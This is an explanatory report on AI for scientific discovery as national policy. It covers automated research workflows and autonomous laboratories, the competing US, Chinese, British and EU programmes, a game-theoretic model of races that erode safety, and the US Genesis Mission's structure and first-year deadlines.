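# AI for scientific discovery as a national priority: government programmes, the risks of automated research, and its oversight

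## What does "AI for science" mean, and how did it become government policy?

AI for science is the use of artificial intelligence to produce scientific knowledge. The term covers anything from predicting the shape of a single protein to running a whole study, from literature search to finished paper. The practice predates the name. In the 1960s and 1970s, Stanford researchers developed DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a laboratory instrument. AI for science became prominent in public policy only recently. Between August and November 2025, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all announced large programmes or strategies for it.

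Official definitions of "AI for science" are loose. The U.S. Department of Energy's *AI for Science* (2020) applies the term to any method that builds models from data and uses them, alone or alongside simulation, to advance research. *China launches special deployment of 'AI for Science'* (Yang, 2023) reports the Chinese definition as the "deep integration" of machine learning and scientific research. Almost any statistical work on a large dataset would qualify under either definition, so the label is not very informative unless it is clear which steps of research a system takes over.

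### The search for a battery material, step by step

Those steps form a research workflow, which runs from reading the literature through hypothesis, experiment and analysis to publication. In the search for a better battery material, for example, AI now has some part in every step. In a battery, ions (charged atoms) move between two electrodes through a liquid or solid electrolyte. Progress on solid electrolytes is slow, according to *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026), because the data are scattered, simulations that work for one material often fail for another, and each round of experiments takes a long time.

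A chemist starts by finding out what others have tried. A large language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, can search papers, summarise them and collect the reported measurements in one table.

*Expert-Guided LLM Reasoning for Battery Discovery* (2025) describes ChatBattery, a system that uses a language model to propose materials for the cathode, the positive electrode. A search program then removes any compounds already listed in the Materials Project, a public database. The model also ranks candidates by comparing two at a time and naming the one with the higher voltage. Its developers warn that language models still invent things, so they check the remaining candidates with calculations and then in the laboratory.

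The calculation usually uses density functional theory, a method from quantum physics that estimates how electrons are arranged in a material. This estimate helps predict whether the material will hold together and what voltage it might give. Because these calculations are slow, researchers train machine-learning models on their results to approximate the forces between atoms in a small fraction of the time.

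Even after this sifting, there are far more candidates than anyone can make. Active learning helps researchers choose among them. A model estimates how well each untested candidate will perform and how uncertain that estimate is, and these estimates determine which tests to run next. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes a search by Ma, Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu that began with only 58 measurements and a list of one million possible electrolytes. In each of seven rounds, they made and tested about ten candidates and added the results to the data. These experiments, some 70 in all, covered 0.007 per cent of the list and yielded four new solvent chemistries that rival the best existing electrolytes in repeated charging and discharging. The review calls this a rare case because the search used only measured values, while most such loops use computed ones.

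A person or machine then has to make the material and test it, which can take a long time because batteries are designed to last for years. *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026) describes models that shorten the wait by predicting a battery's life from its first few charging cycles. Other models extract chemical information from the voltage curves. A language model can then draft the paper, though a fluent draft is not evidence that the battery works.

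### Four degrees of automation

In that example different systems did different amounts of the work. It helps to separate four degrees.

A *predictive model* takes an input, such as a compound, and returns an estimate, such as its voltage. People choose the question, the data and the measure of success. An *assistant* answers requests. A chemist might ask it to summarise ten papers or repair a piece of code, then read the reply and decide what to do with it. An *AI agent* pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory machines. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) formally describes a modest kind of agent that works on a task set by a researcher. The agent receives a goal and a set of tools, and a policy (a rule for choosing what to do) turns these into a finite sequence of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on to a_T. A human still supplies the hypothesis,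 and control returns to the scientist after the last action.

The fourth degree is the *closed loop*, in which the results of one experiment automatically decide the next. In the cycle King (2026) describes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, software holds a model of what is known so far, selects an experiment and translates it into instructions for laboratory machines. The machines carry out the experiment, and the software analyses the data, updates the model and selects again. Unlike an agent that only runs code, a closed loop operates physical equipment. King points out that a wrong command to a laboratory is more serious than a false sentence because it can damage equipment or create a hazard.

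Other papers divide the scale differently. King has six levels, from ordinary computation to open-ended science with no human in the discovery process. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) has three: tool, analyst and scientist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) has five, and its top level, also labelled "closed-loop", requires only that results feed back into the next step. The AI Scientist, a 2024 program that ran machine-learning experiments on a computer and wrote them up, reaches that level. King classes the same program as a computational agent with no physical automation. The phrase "closed loop" in a funding announcement therefore does not necessarily mean that a laboratory is involved. The rest of this report uses it only for systems that include one.

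More automation also doesn't guarantee better science. King notes that a system confined to one narrow experimental space may make an important discovery, while a fully autonomous one may produce trivial or wrong results. He reserves the term "AI Scientist" for systems that form and revise hypotheses as well as optimise. He traces such systems back to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes, which he considers the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam came from King's own project, so he has an interest in claiming it was first. He judges that no existing system matches the breadth and independence of a first-rate human scientist.

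### Foundation models, AI-ready data and autonomous laboratories

Government programmes mostly pay for three kinds of thing besides computers, and each has a name that recurs in the policy documents.

A scientific foundation model is a large model trained on scientific data that can be adapted to many tasks in a field. Researchers traditionally trained a separate model for each task, such as one for the voltage of cathodes and another for their stability. A foundation model learns general patterns once from a large, varied dataset, and a research group can then adapt it to a specific problem with far fewer examples. It differs from a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, mainly in its training data. David Turk, then US deputy energy secretary, asked his audience to imagine a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims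 to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024).

Such models need AI-ready data, which means data cleaned, labelled and documented well enough to train or query AI systems. Most laboratory records don't meet this standard. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee, which advises the US Department of Energy, reported that scientific datasets are often sparse, unlabelled, inconsistent in form and expensive to collect (ASCAC, 2020). A battery measurement without the temperature or the purity of the solvent may be useless to anyone but the person who took it. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) favours collecting new data over cleaning up old records, because a laboratory can design new data for the problem. It makes exceptions for irreplaceable records, such as decades of measurements from fusion experiments.

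In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, robots run experiments that software chooses. The best-known early example in Britain is the mobile robotic chemist at the University of Liverpool. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes how the robot searched for better photocatalysts (materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction) to produce hydrogen from water. It moved freely around the laboratory and carried out 688 experiments in eight days.

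The experiments varied ten things at once, which makes such a search hard for people. If each had only five possible settings, there would be nearly ten million combinations, and 688 experiments would cover fewer than one in 14,000. The robot's software used a batched Bayesian search, which fitted a statistical model to the results so far, used it to judge which untried mixtures looked promising and which had uncertain results, and sent the robot a batch containing some of each. The search kept ingredients that helped and dropped those that hurt. The best mixtures it found were six times as active as the ones it started with.

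Andrew Cooper, who led the project, said in the University of Liverpool's *Experiment too big?* that the aim was "to automate the researcher, rather than the instruments". A conventional automated line must be built around one kind of experiment, but a robot that moves between instruments can in principle work in an ordinary laboratory and switch to another problem.

Five years later the UK government cited the robot as having discovered a new catalyst "without human intervention". That claim is stronger than the one in the paper. The robot worked by itself for eight days, but the researchers had chosen the problem and the ten variables, and it found a much better mixture within those limits. That is level three of five on King's scale, which means real autonomy within boundaries set by people.

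### From single projects to national programmes

The success that politicians mention most often is AlphaFold 2, a predictive model from the London company DeepMind. It estimates a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. A database of its predictions now covers more than 200 million proteins. In October 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures, and the other half went to David Baker of the University of Washington for designing new proteins by computer. The lesson for governments was mixed, because a company had done the work but had trained the model on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive that publicly funded scientists had filled over decades.

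US policy on AI for science began five years before the prize made the field respectable to a wide public. The US Department of Energy runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's largest supercomputers. Meetings that its laboratories held in 2007 grew into the exascale programme, which built machines capable of a billion billion calculations a second. By 2019 that programme was well advanced, and the laboratories wanted a successor. A slide headed "Why are we here?" in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI for Science Town Halls* (2019) lists "ideas for the next big thing, complementing exascale". More than 1,000 scientists and engineers attended the four town halls that year, and the resulting report already mentions the "self-driving" laboratory.

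In September 2020, the advisory committee turned the idea into a proposal for a ten-year initiative with funding on the scale of the exascale programme. It argued mainly that the market would not supply the AI that science needed. Companies had developed AI using plentiful data and could accept errors that a physicist could not, whereas scientists needed methods that obeyed known physical laws, gave the uncertainty of their results and, ideally, could be proved correct.

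After a further round of workshops, the U.S. Department of Energy made a more urgent case in *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023). The report appeared just after ChatGPT, which had gained 100 million users while the report was being compiled. It called the international contest over AI more consequential than any race of the past 60 years, and complained that industry was drawing talent from the laboratories into commercial work whose goals only partly matched the department's.

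A named programme, the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology initiative (FASST), followed in May 2024. It was meant to provide AI-ready data, new supercomputers, models and applications, much the same list as later programmes. In July Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill that would have given it $2.4 billion a year for five years, Utility Dive reported. But Congress must appropriate money before a US agency can spend it, and as of November 2024 it had appropriated none for FASST.

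China moved from planning to starting a programme sooner. On 27 March 2023 the Chinese government announced that its science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China had begun a joint AI for Science project, covering basic disciplines and applied fields such as drug development and crop breeding. The ministry promised to build specialised research platforms and speed up work on a national platform for public computing power. *Special Project of AI for Science Unveiled* (Li, 2023) adds that research bodies were to open their data under a system of graded access. The official notice gives no budget.

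Project grants continued alongside the national programme, which funded what they could not. Four days after that announcement, the same foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China, issued its *Notice on the Release of the "Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects"* (2023), which invited researchers to apply for individual grants in AI methods, with medicine, biology and physics among the main uses.

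Four announcements then came within four months. In August 2025 China's "AI+" policy put science and technology first among six priority areas, according to HK01's Chinese-language news report *內地將｢科學智能｣寫入新質生產力文件 進入AI重塑科研範式階段*. The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October, and the UK government followed on 20 November. On 24 November President Trump signed the order creating the US programme, the Genesis Mission.

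Part of the explanation is the cost of this kind of research. A grant normally pays one team to answer one question. The Liverpool robot had that sort of funding from a charity, the Leverhulme Trust, and from a public research council. Cooper's group also had the Materials Innovation Factory, an £81 million facility founded by the university and Unilever. An ordinary project grant cannot pay for a building like that, a supercomputer, or the decades of measurements behind a foundation model, and many teams can use them once they exist. This is a good argument for shared infrastructure, but it is less useful for deciding how much to spend. In the United States, the people who made this argument largely worked for the laboratories that would receive the money.

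It also doesn't explain the timing, since the American version was complete by 2020 and went largely unfunded for years. By late 2025, AI systems had begun to carry out research steps as well as predict results, which the UK government summed up as "from prediction to action". Private investors had put almost $1 billion into a handful of companies that hoped to automate discovery. Governments were also watching one another. British ministers wrote that their institutions could be "leapfrogged", and that the country "must follow the US, the EU, and others" in having a national strategy. Manchin had argued for the FASST bill in similar terms, urging the United States to act "before our adversaries do". These politicians were arguing for funding, so their statements are better evidence of which arguments worked in politics than of how large the danger was.

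## Why do governments treat it as a national race, and is that reasoning sound?

Governments give four main reasons for treating AI for science as a national contest: dominance, self-reliance, the fear of being overtaken, and sovereignty. These overlap but require different things. To be self-reliant, a country only has to manage without its rivals; it doesn't have to stay ahead of everyone else, as dominance requires.

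### The four arguments

The American version is the most openly competitive. In the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created the programme, President Trump declares that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025), lists one aim as "to win and stay ahead in the AI race".

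The race in these passages is over AI, and science is one of its uses. The administration expects AI and science to benefit each other. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that work on the mission's hardest scientific problems would also test new AI methods and so improve American AI (Kratsios (2026), in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science*).

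The comparison with the Manhattan Project is loose. That project had one product, one customer and strict secrecy. The Genesis Mission covers fields from fusion to biotechnology, and the order lists publications among the outcomes that the energy secretary must report. The Manhattan Project was also a race against a rival that had largely dropped out. Germany scaled back its bomb programme in 1942, but the Allies were not certain of this until late 1944.

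Chinese leaders usually speak of self-reliance, meaning that Chinese science should not depend on technology another country can withhold. The worry is practical, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The "AI+" policy from China's State Council, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and supporting software, and names "security and controllability" among its guiding requirements. It also describes AI as an international public good and promises open-source models and help for poorer countries. These positions are compatible, because a government that cannot count on buying foreign systems has good reason to want open ones in wide use.

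China's stated ambitions have since grown beyond self-reliance. The state-run newspaper Global Times reports a programme of ten frontier projects, on subjects from dark matter to synthetic cells, and presents it as a move from catching up to original discovery. Yin Hejun, the science minister, said China was changing from "a participant and contributor" in world science to "a pioneer and leader". His ministry's research priorities for 2026 to 2030 include "smart scientist systems".

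Britain's fear of being "leapfrogged" by faster rivals is natural for a country that ranks near the top but not first. The UK government ranks Britain fourth in the world for the quality of its AI research and third as a destination for elite AI researchers. It concedes that Britain cannot lead in every field, so it concentrates on five.

The European Union usually speaks of sovereignty, meaning the ability to make its own choices about technology because it does not depend on foreign companies for computers, models and data. Americans use the word too. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report to the president, Kratsios (2026) writes that sovereignty over a critical technology often means being able to make it at home, and that leadership can also mean supplying the platforms on which partners build their economies. These aims conflict when European scientists run their work on an American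 platform, because what the United States considers leadership is the dependence the EU wants to avoid.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

A fifth argument comes from economics and needs no rival at all. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation common to many models of long-run growth:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

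Bloom and colleagues found that keeping chip density doubling at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. On average, each researcher therefore contributes less than an eighteenth as much to that growth as before. They report the same pattern across other industries, products and firms.

Kratsios builds on this work. He says research productivity for chips falls by 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. In farming, research effort has grown between 3-fold and 25-fold since 1969, depending on the measure, while crop yield growth has stayed mostly flat. In medicine, the years of life saved per clinical trial peaked in the mid-1980s. Kratsios also says the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen eighty-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. At that rate the fall would take about 57 years, so the two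 figures fit a series that ends in about 2007.

If research productivity keeps falling, a country can maintain growth only by adding researchers, and it will eventually run out of people to add. AI could raise research productivity, as when a tool speeds up a chemist's work, or effectively add researchers, as when an agent runs studies by itself. The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, which would reverse about one decade of decline at the rate measured for chips.

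The finding depends on how productivity is measured, and a short comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions that choice. Bloom and colleagues expect a constant number of researchers to produce a constant percentage growth rate. By that standard, going from a thousand transistors on a chip to two thousand is the same achievement as going from a billion to two billion. Someone who counted the transistors added would conclude that researchers had become vastly more productive. The percentage standard suits a question about economic growth, which economists measure in percentages, but the finding doesn't prove that scientists are getting worse at science.

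People also disagree about the cause of the slowdown. One possibility is that the easy discoveries have already been made. Kratsios accepts that mature fields may slow down, but replies that people have often mistaken a lack of tools for a lack of things left to discover. Max Planck's professor told him that physics was nearly complete, and Planck then helped to found quantum mechanics. Kratsios mostly blames institutions for the recent slowdown, citing a study in which scientists spent nearly half of their federally funded research time on paperwork. If he is right, AI is only part of the remedy, and he himself writes that it will run into the same frictions.

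Falling research productivity is a reason to spend more on better research tools, and perhaps to share the cost, but it is not a reason for countries to race each other. A method that doubles the density of chips works in any country able to use it, whoever thought of it first.

### What does a country gain by being first?

AlphaFold shows how hard it can be to say which country has won. British ministers claim Hassabis and Jumper, who led its development, as part of Britain's AI heritage, but an American company owns DeepMind, where they built it, and a biologist in Beijing can look up the same protein structures as one in Cambridge.

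Kratsios's own examples raise a further difficulty, because in all three the United States was first to the science but companies elsewhere built the industry. Americans invented the flat-panel display, and Asian manufacturers captured the market. Americans also pioneered lithium-ion batteries, but Asian companies now dominate their supply chains and, as a result, research on battery chemistry. American researchers developed much of the technology behind extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced chips, yet the only company that can make the machines is based in Europe.

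Kratsios concludes that the country must also get better at turning discoveries into products. He concedes that AI will help competitors' scientists too, so an advantage in science alone will probably shrink as the tools spread. This is a significant admission from the administration's chief advocate of AI for science, because a programme that speeds up discovery without improving manufacturing could give others more discoveries to use.

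Still, a country does gain some things by being first, and they vary in how long they last.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. The UK government credits the university and company behind Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory with more than 200 patents and over £400 million a year in sales growth. But patents belong to companies and universities, which can manufacture abroad, and a foreign company can patent its inventions in Britain or the United States.

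The advantage of being first is clearer with weapons, because governments keep the results secret and a few years can matter. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Supply chains can give an even longer lead. Revenue from each generation of chips helps to fund the next, and whoever controls a step that others cannot copy can set the standards or refuse to sell. But this power goes to the country that makes the product, as the lithography example shows.

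Talented people move to places that lead. In 2024, people on temporary visas made up around half of the new PhDs from American universities in computer science and mathematics who had confirmed plans after graduation. Kratsios treats this as a sign of dependence and a security problem, since foreign governments recruit some of these graduates back. But it is also a benefit of leading, because those students could have gone elsewhere. Trump's letter commissioning the report asks for a research system that "attracts top talent".

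Unpublished data may become the most valuable of these advantages, because scientific foundation models are trained on data. Journal articles usually report what worked, while a laboratory's own records also contain failed mixtures and abandoned settings, which can be used to train a model but which foreign readers never see. The UK government calls high-quality datasets "internationally important strategic assets". The Genesis order calls for training models on federal scientific data, which the White House describes as the largest such collection in the world, and it requires officials to vet outside users and enforce export controls. The more a country relies on this advantage, the less it can share, which is a disadvantage if its own scientists also learn from what others share.

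### Roosevelt's science policy and Trump's

Kratsios modelled his report on Vannevar Bush's *Science: The Endless Frontier* (1945), as the science magazine Eos noted. Bush was President Roosevelt's science adviser, and his report laid the basis for federal funding of university research. Trump's letter to Kratsios deliberately echoes the one Roosevelt sent to Bush.

Patrick McCray, a historian of science at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared Trump's letter with Roosevelt's in an interview with NPR (Riddle, in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*). He found little in Trump's letter to match Roosevelt's call for a war against disease or the hope of longer lives, and described the new aim as "fundamentally economic". McCray thinks the research that the Genesis Mission funds is worthwhile, but he objects that the wider vision leaves out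 other things, including much of the social sciences. He pointed out that Kratsios's report mentions AI more than 100 times but never mentions climate.

The letters support McCray's point about emphasis. The first of Trump's three questions is how the United States can remain the "unrivaled world leader" in critical technologies. The third is how science can improve the lives of all Americans, and he promises to make the country healthier, but he sets no medical goal.

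Rivalry was also part of the argument in 1945, when Bush warned that a nation which depends on others for its basic science "will be slow in its industrial progress". Kratsios quotes the warning with approval, but it has proved wrong in one respect. The Asian companies that took over displays and batteries relied on American science and still progressed quickly.

The emphasis on competition affects which scientists get money. Farren Isaacs, a synthetic biologist at Yale, told NPR that he was trying to renew a federal grant when officials abruptly ended the programme that funded it. He then won Genesis funding because his laboratory was already developing AI to design genomes. The administration has cancelled or frozen thousands of grants that it says did not match its priorities. Researchers whose subjects have no obvious use for AI have less chance of replacing a lost grant with Genesis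 funding.

### How racing erodes caution

Competition can also make people work less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of this problem in a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. They suggest that the model also applies to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. Each then picks a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

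Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for hostility. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* = 1.

Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. In return it accepts an extra risk *ε* of disaster whenever it wins, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

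*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The teams choose complete safety if *μ*, the importance of skill in deciding the race, is at least as large as *en*, the level of hostility between teams multiplied by the number of teams. Safety falls as hostility or the number of teams increases. It rises with *μ*, because skimping on precautions gains a team little when skill decides the race.

The race becomes more dangerous when the teams know each other's positions. If everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. This stops being worthwhile once *s* − Δ is no better than the *s*(1 − *e*) it expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake, so a narrower lead makes the winner less safe.

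Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams does not always increase the danger. When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues derived all these percentages from their assumptions and had no data on real races, so the percentages show whether each factor raises or lowers the risk, but not how likely a real disaster is.

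### Does the model describe science?

Parts of the race model apply to AI for scientific discovery. Precautions slow research down, whether a person is checking an AI agent's instructions before a robot carries them out or a company is screening an order for DNA. Governments that describe a rival's progress as a threat are also raising something like *e*, the model's measure of enmity between competitors.

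Some evidence links racing to looser rules. AFP's *Trump launches 'Genesis Mission' to speed AI-driven research* (2025) describes the mission as part of an "aggressive, low-regulation strategy" for staying ahead of China. Kratsios wants regulators to give more weight to the costs of inaction and to let companies try new technologies under controlled conditions. The administration also favours deregulation for other reasons, so this does not prove that competition caused the policy. Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, acknowledged that many people in AI worry about scaling these systems up quickly. He answered, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026), that advances in fusion or quantum computing would win the doubters over. But a successful fusion experiment would provide very little evidence about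 whether the systems are safe.

The Genesis order contains many safeguards, including cybersecurity standards and the vetting of users, but most of them protect the programme from theft and spying. Governments in a race have strong reason to invest in that kind of protection because it preserves their lead. The precautions that competitors are expected to cut in the model are those against accidents.

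The model fits less well in other ways, mainly because science has no single finish line. If a second team finds a different drug for the same disease, that drug is still useful, and a team that repeats the first one's experiment tests whether the result is real. Hostility is also low for most discoveries, because a published cure helps patients in rival countries, and in the model a team that does not care who wins has no reason to cut corners. The disaster in the model wipes out the value of the race for every team, but most laboratory failures do not harm everyone. A ruined batch of electrolyte, for example, sets one group back a week.

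Skill probably matters more than risk-taking in much of this work too. Someone searching for a battery material needs good data and instruments, and skipping a safety check would save very little time. In the model's terms, *μ* is high and the danger is low. The model fits better where one result brings a decisive advantage and a mistake could spread beyond the laboratory. Some military and biological research meets that description, and the automation of AI research might too.

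National programmes also change the number of teams. The Genesis Mission puts national laboratories, companies and universities on a common platform, much like the team mergers that Armstrong and colleagues recommend. But it does so in the name of beating another country, which raises hostility between the remaining teams. In the table, when teams know each other's capabilities, going from five moderately hostile teams to two fully hostile ones lowers the risk slightly, from 45 to 42 per cent. Relations between countries are also more mixed than a single value of *e* can represent. Britain and the United States have agreed to develop scientific datasets together, and the Genesis order provides for international collaboration.

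### The danger of falling behind

Supporters of racing can reply that caution is also risky, because if a less careful country wins, the careful one has given up its influence and the world still faces the danger.

The model supports this reply. If two fully hostile teams with *μ* = 1 know nothing about each other's capability, each chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If one team then adopts complete safety and the other changes nothing, the careful team's chance of winning drops from one in two to one in eight, while the chance of disaster falls only to about 44 per cent. If both teams adopted complete safety, each would still win half the time and the disaster would not happen. Caution by one side therefore looks futile, but an agreement between rivals is valuable, provided each can check that the other is keeping to it.

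Security also involves harms that are not in the model. A rival that leads in a critical technology might use it for weapons or cut off supplies, and a country without experts in the field may not recognise a threat in time to prepare a defence. Armstrong and colleagues mention values of *e* above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed, but do not analyse them.

How urgent this is depends partly on how close the rivals are, which varies with the measure. Kratsios reports that China's research spending has reached parity with America's by some measures, after adjusting for the lower cost of goods and labour in China. Without that adjustment, the official Chinese total for 2025 was about $550 billion, according to Global Times, while American companies alone spend around $700 billion a year. The adjusted figure is a better guide to how many scientists the money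 can employ, but the unadjusted one is more useful for judging what it can buy on world markets, such as imported instruments and chips.

The security argument is also narrower than talk of a race suggests. To avoid dependence or surprise, a country needs to stay near the front in the technologies that matter for its security, but it doesn't need to come first in all of science. Kratsios accepts that no nation can lead everywhere. He would have the United States press its advantage in some technologies, keep adversaries from dominating others, and leave the less strategic ones to its partners. Advanced chips and code-breaking clearly need strategic attention, while a malaria treatment doesn't, whoever discovers it. Batteries are harder to classify, because much of the chemistry is public and the factories are mostly in Asia.

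## How does the United States' Genesis Mission work?

The Genesis Mission is a Department of Energy programme that other federal agencies have since joined. President Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by executive order, an instruction from a president to federal agencies. An order can assign tasks and set deadlines, but the legal research group LawAI points out that it cannot provide new money or legal powers. The order makes many of its tasks "subject to available appropriations", and Scientific American noted that the mission had no defined budget when it began.

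### Who runs the mission, and what must they build?

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, carries out the mission within his department and may appoint someone to run it day to day. He chose Darío Gil, his under secretary for science, who joined the government in September 2025 after more than two decades at IBM. Kratsios, as the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and brings in other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research policy across the government. Wright has more direct power because his department owns the national laboratories and their supercomputers, while Kratsios has to work with agencies whose legal authority the order does not change.

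The Genesis Mission's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform. The White House order lists six things the platform must provide. Three are software: AI frameworks, including agents that explore designs and evaluate experiments; tools for prediction, simulation and design; and foundation models for different sciences. The other three are supercomputers and secure cloud computing to run this software, access to public and proprietary datasets, and experimental and manufacturing equipment that AI can direct.

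In principle, a chemist looking for a battery electrolyte could use all six resources in one search. She would adapt a foundation model to the department's old measurements, run the calculations on a supercomputer and have an agent send the best candidates to a robotic laboratory. The resources are currently in different laboratories, with different file formats and access rules, so connecting them is a large part of the work.

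The department announced the first $320 million in December 2025, for a shared computing environment called the American Science Cloud and for groups of laboratories that will train scientific models. National laboratories received most of the money, including $30 million for Argonne in Illinois (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). A year into the mission, Gil said that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to a common standard but that a "huge amount of effort" remained. He told FedScoop that putting data online for download does not make it AI-ready (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Many scientific instruments also need upgrading before they can feed data to the platform.

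### Did officials meet the deadlines?

The order's main deadlines run from January to November 2026.

| Due date | Task | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January (60 days) | Send Kratsios a list of at least 20 national challenges | The department published 26 in February |
| 22 July (240 days) | Review which federal laboratories have robots that AI could direct | Unclear |
| 21 August (270 days) | Seek to show the platform working on at least one challenge | The department has unveiled a platform, but on which challenge is unclear |
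| 24 November (one year) | Report to the President | Unclear, and the order does not require publication |

The list of challenges is the easiest to check. FedScoop's *Energy Department sets up $293M funding opportunity for Genesis Mission teams* mentions goals such as digital models that make biotechnology less risky to develop, and better ways to manage data centres' energy use. Wright's deadline was for sending the list to Kratsios, who then had 30 days to review it. The list's publication in February fits that timetable but doesn't prove that Wright met his deadline.

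Kratsios also had to work with other agencies on a longer list, which the White House published on 22 July in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The list describes 18 challenges, most involving several agencies. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs will combine health records with genetic data to detect disease earlier, and NASA will search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Other challenges concern childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapon components. None of the 18 descriptions includes a completion date or a numerical target, so it will be hard to tell whether a challenge has been met.

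Whether the platform deadline was met is harder to judge. On 22 July, a month before the deadline, the White House already said the platform "connects researchers with data, compute, and AI tools", and FedScoop lists its unveiling among the first year's achievements. But the order called for a demonstration on a specific challenge, and neither account identifies one. The order's wording is also lenient, since Wright only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability.

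FedScoop's anniversary article of 23 November mentions neither the review of robotic laboratories nor the report to the President. The review was due on the day the White House made autonomous laboratories one of its 18 challenges. In that announcement, the White House promised to build such laboratories, whereas the order required a review of what existing ones could already do.

The annual report is the most important document for judging the programme. It must cover how well the platform works, who uses it, what companies contribute, and what "measurable scientific advances" have resulted. If the government doesn't publish it, outsiders will have to rely mainly on press releases and interviews.

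### From a challenge to an agent: the accelerator project

In March 2026 the department set aside $293 million and invited teams to propose work on one or more of the 26 challenges. Small teams could win $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months (Phase I). Large teams could win three to five times as much for three years (Phase II).

The Department of Energy received more than 5,000 proposals. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil called this a departmental record, about two and a half times the next largest response. On 22 July the department chose 278, roughly one in 18. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations four, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects*.

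Another 12 Phase II awards followed on 8 October. One went to the Multi-Office Accelerator Team Core (MOAT-Core), led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Particle accelerators speed up beams of particles with electric fields and steer them with magnets. Physicists use accelerators to study the structure of matter, and other scientists use the X-rays that some accelerators produce to examine proteins or battery materials. Keeping a beam stable means adjusting many settings at once. A large accelerator can have up to a million control variables, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*, which summarises a Science News report.

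ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* does not link this project to a challenge. The closest match on the White House's July list is the challenge on autonomous laboratories, which scientists should be able to "run and replicate from anywhere in the country".

To build the agent, the team is starting with an existing AI assistant for accelerators, which it will extend to more facilities and equip with digital twins, ExecutiveGov reports. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular machine that engineers keep up to date with measurements from the real one. If an operator asked for a narrower beam, the agent could read the relevant settings, test changes on the twin, apply the ones that worked to the real accelerator, measure the beam and try again. Testing on the twin first is useful because a bad setting on the real machine can waste scarce beam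 time or damage equipment.

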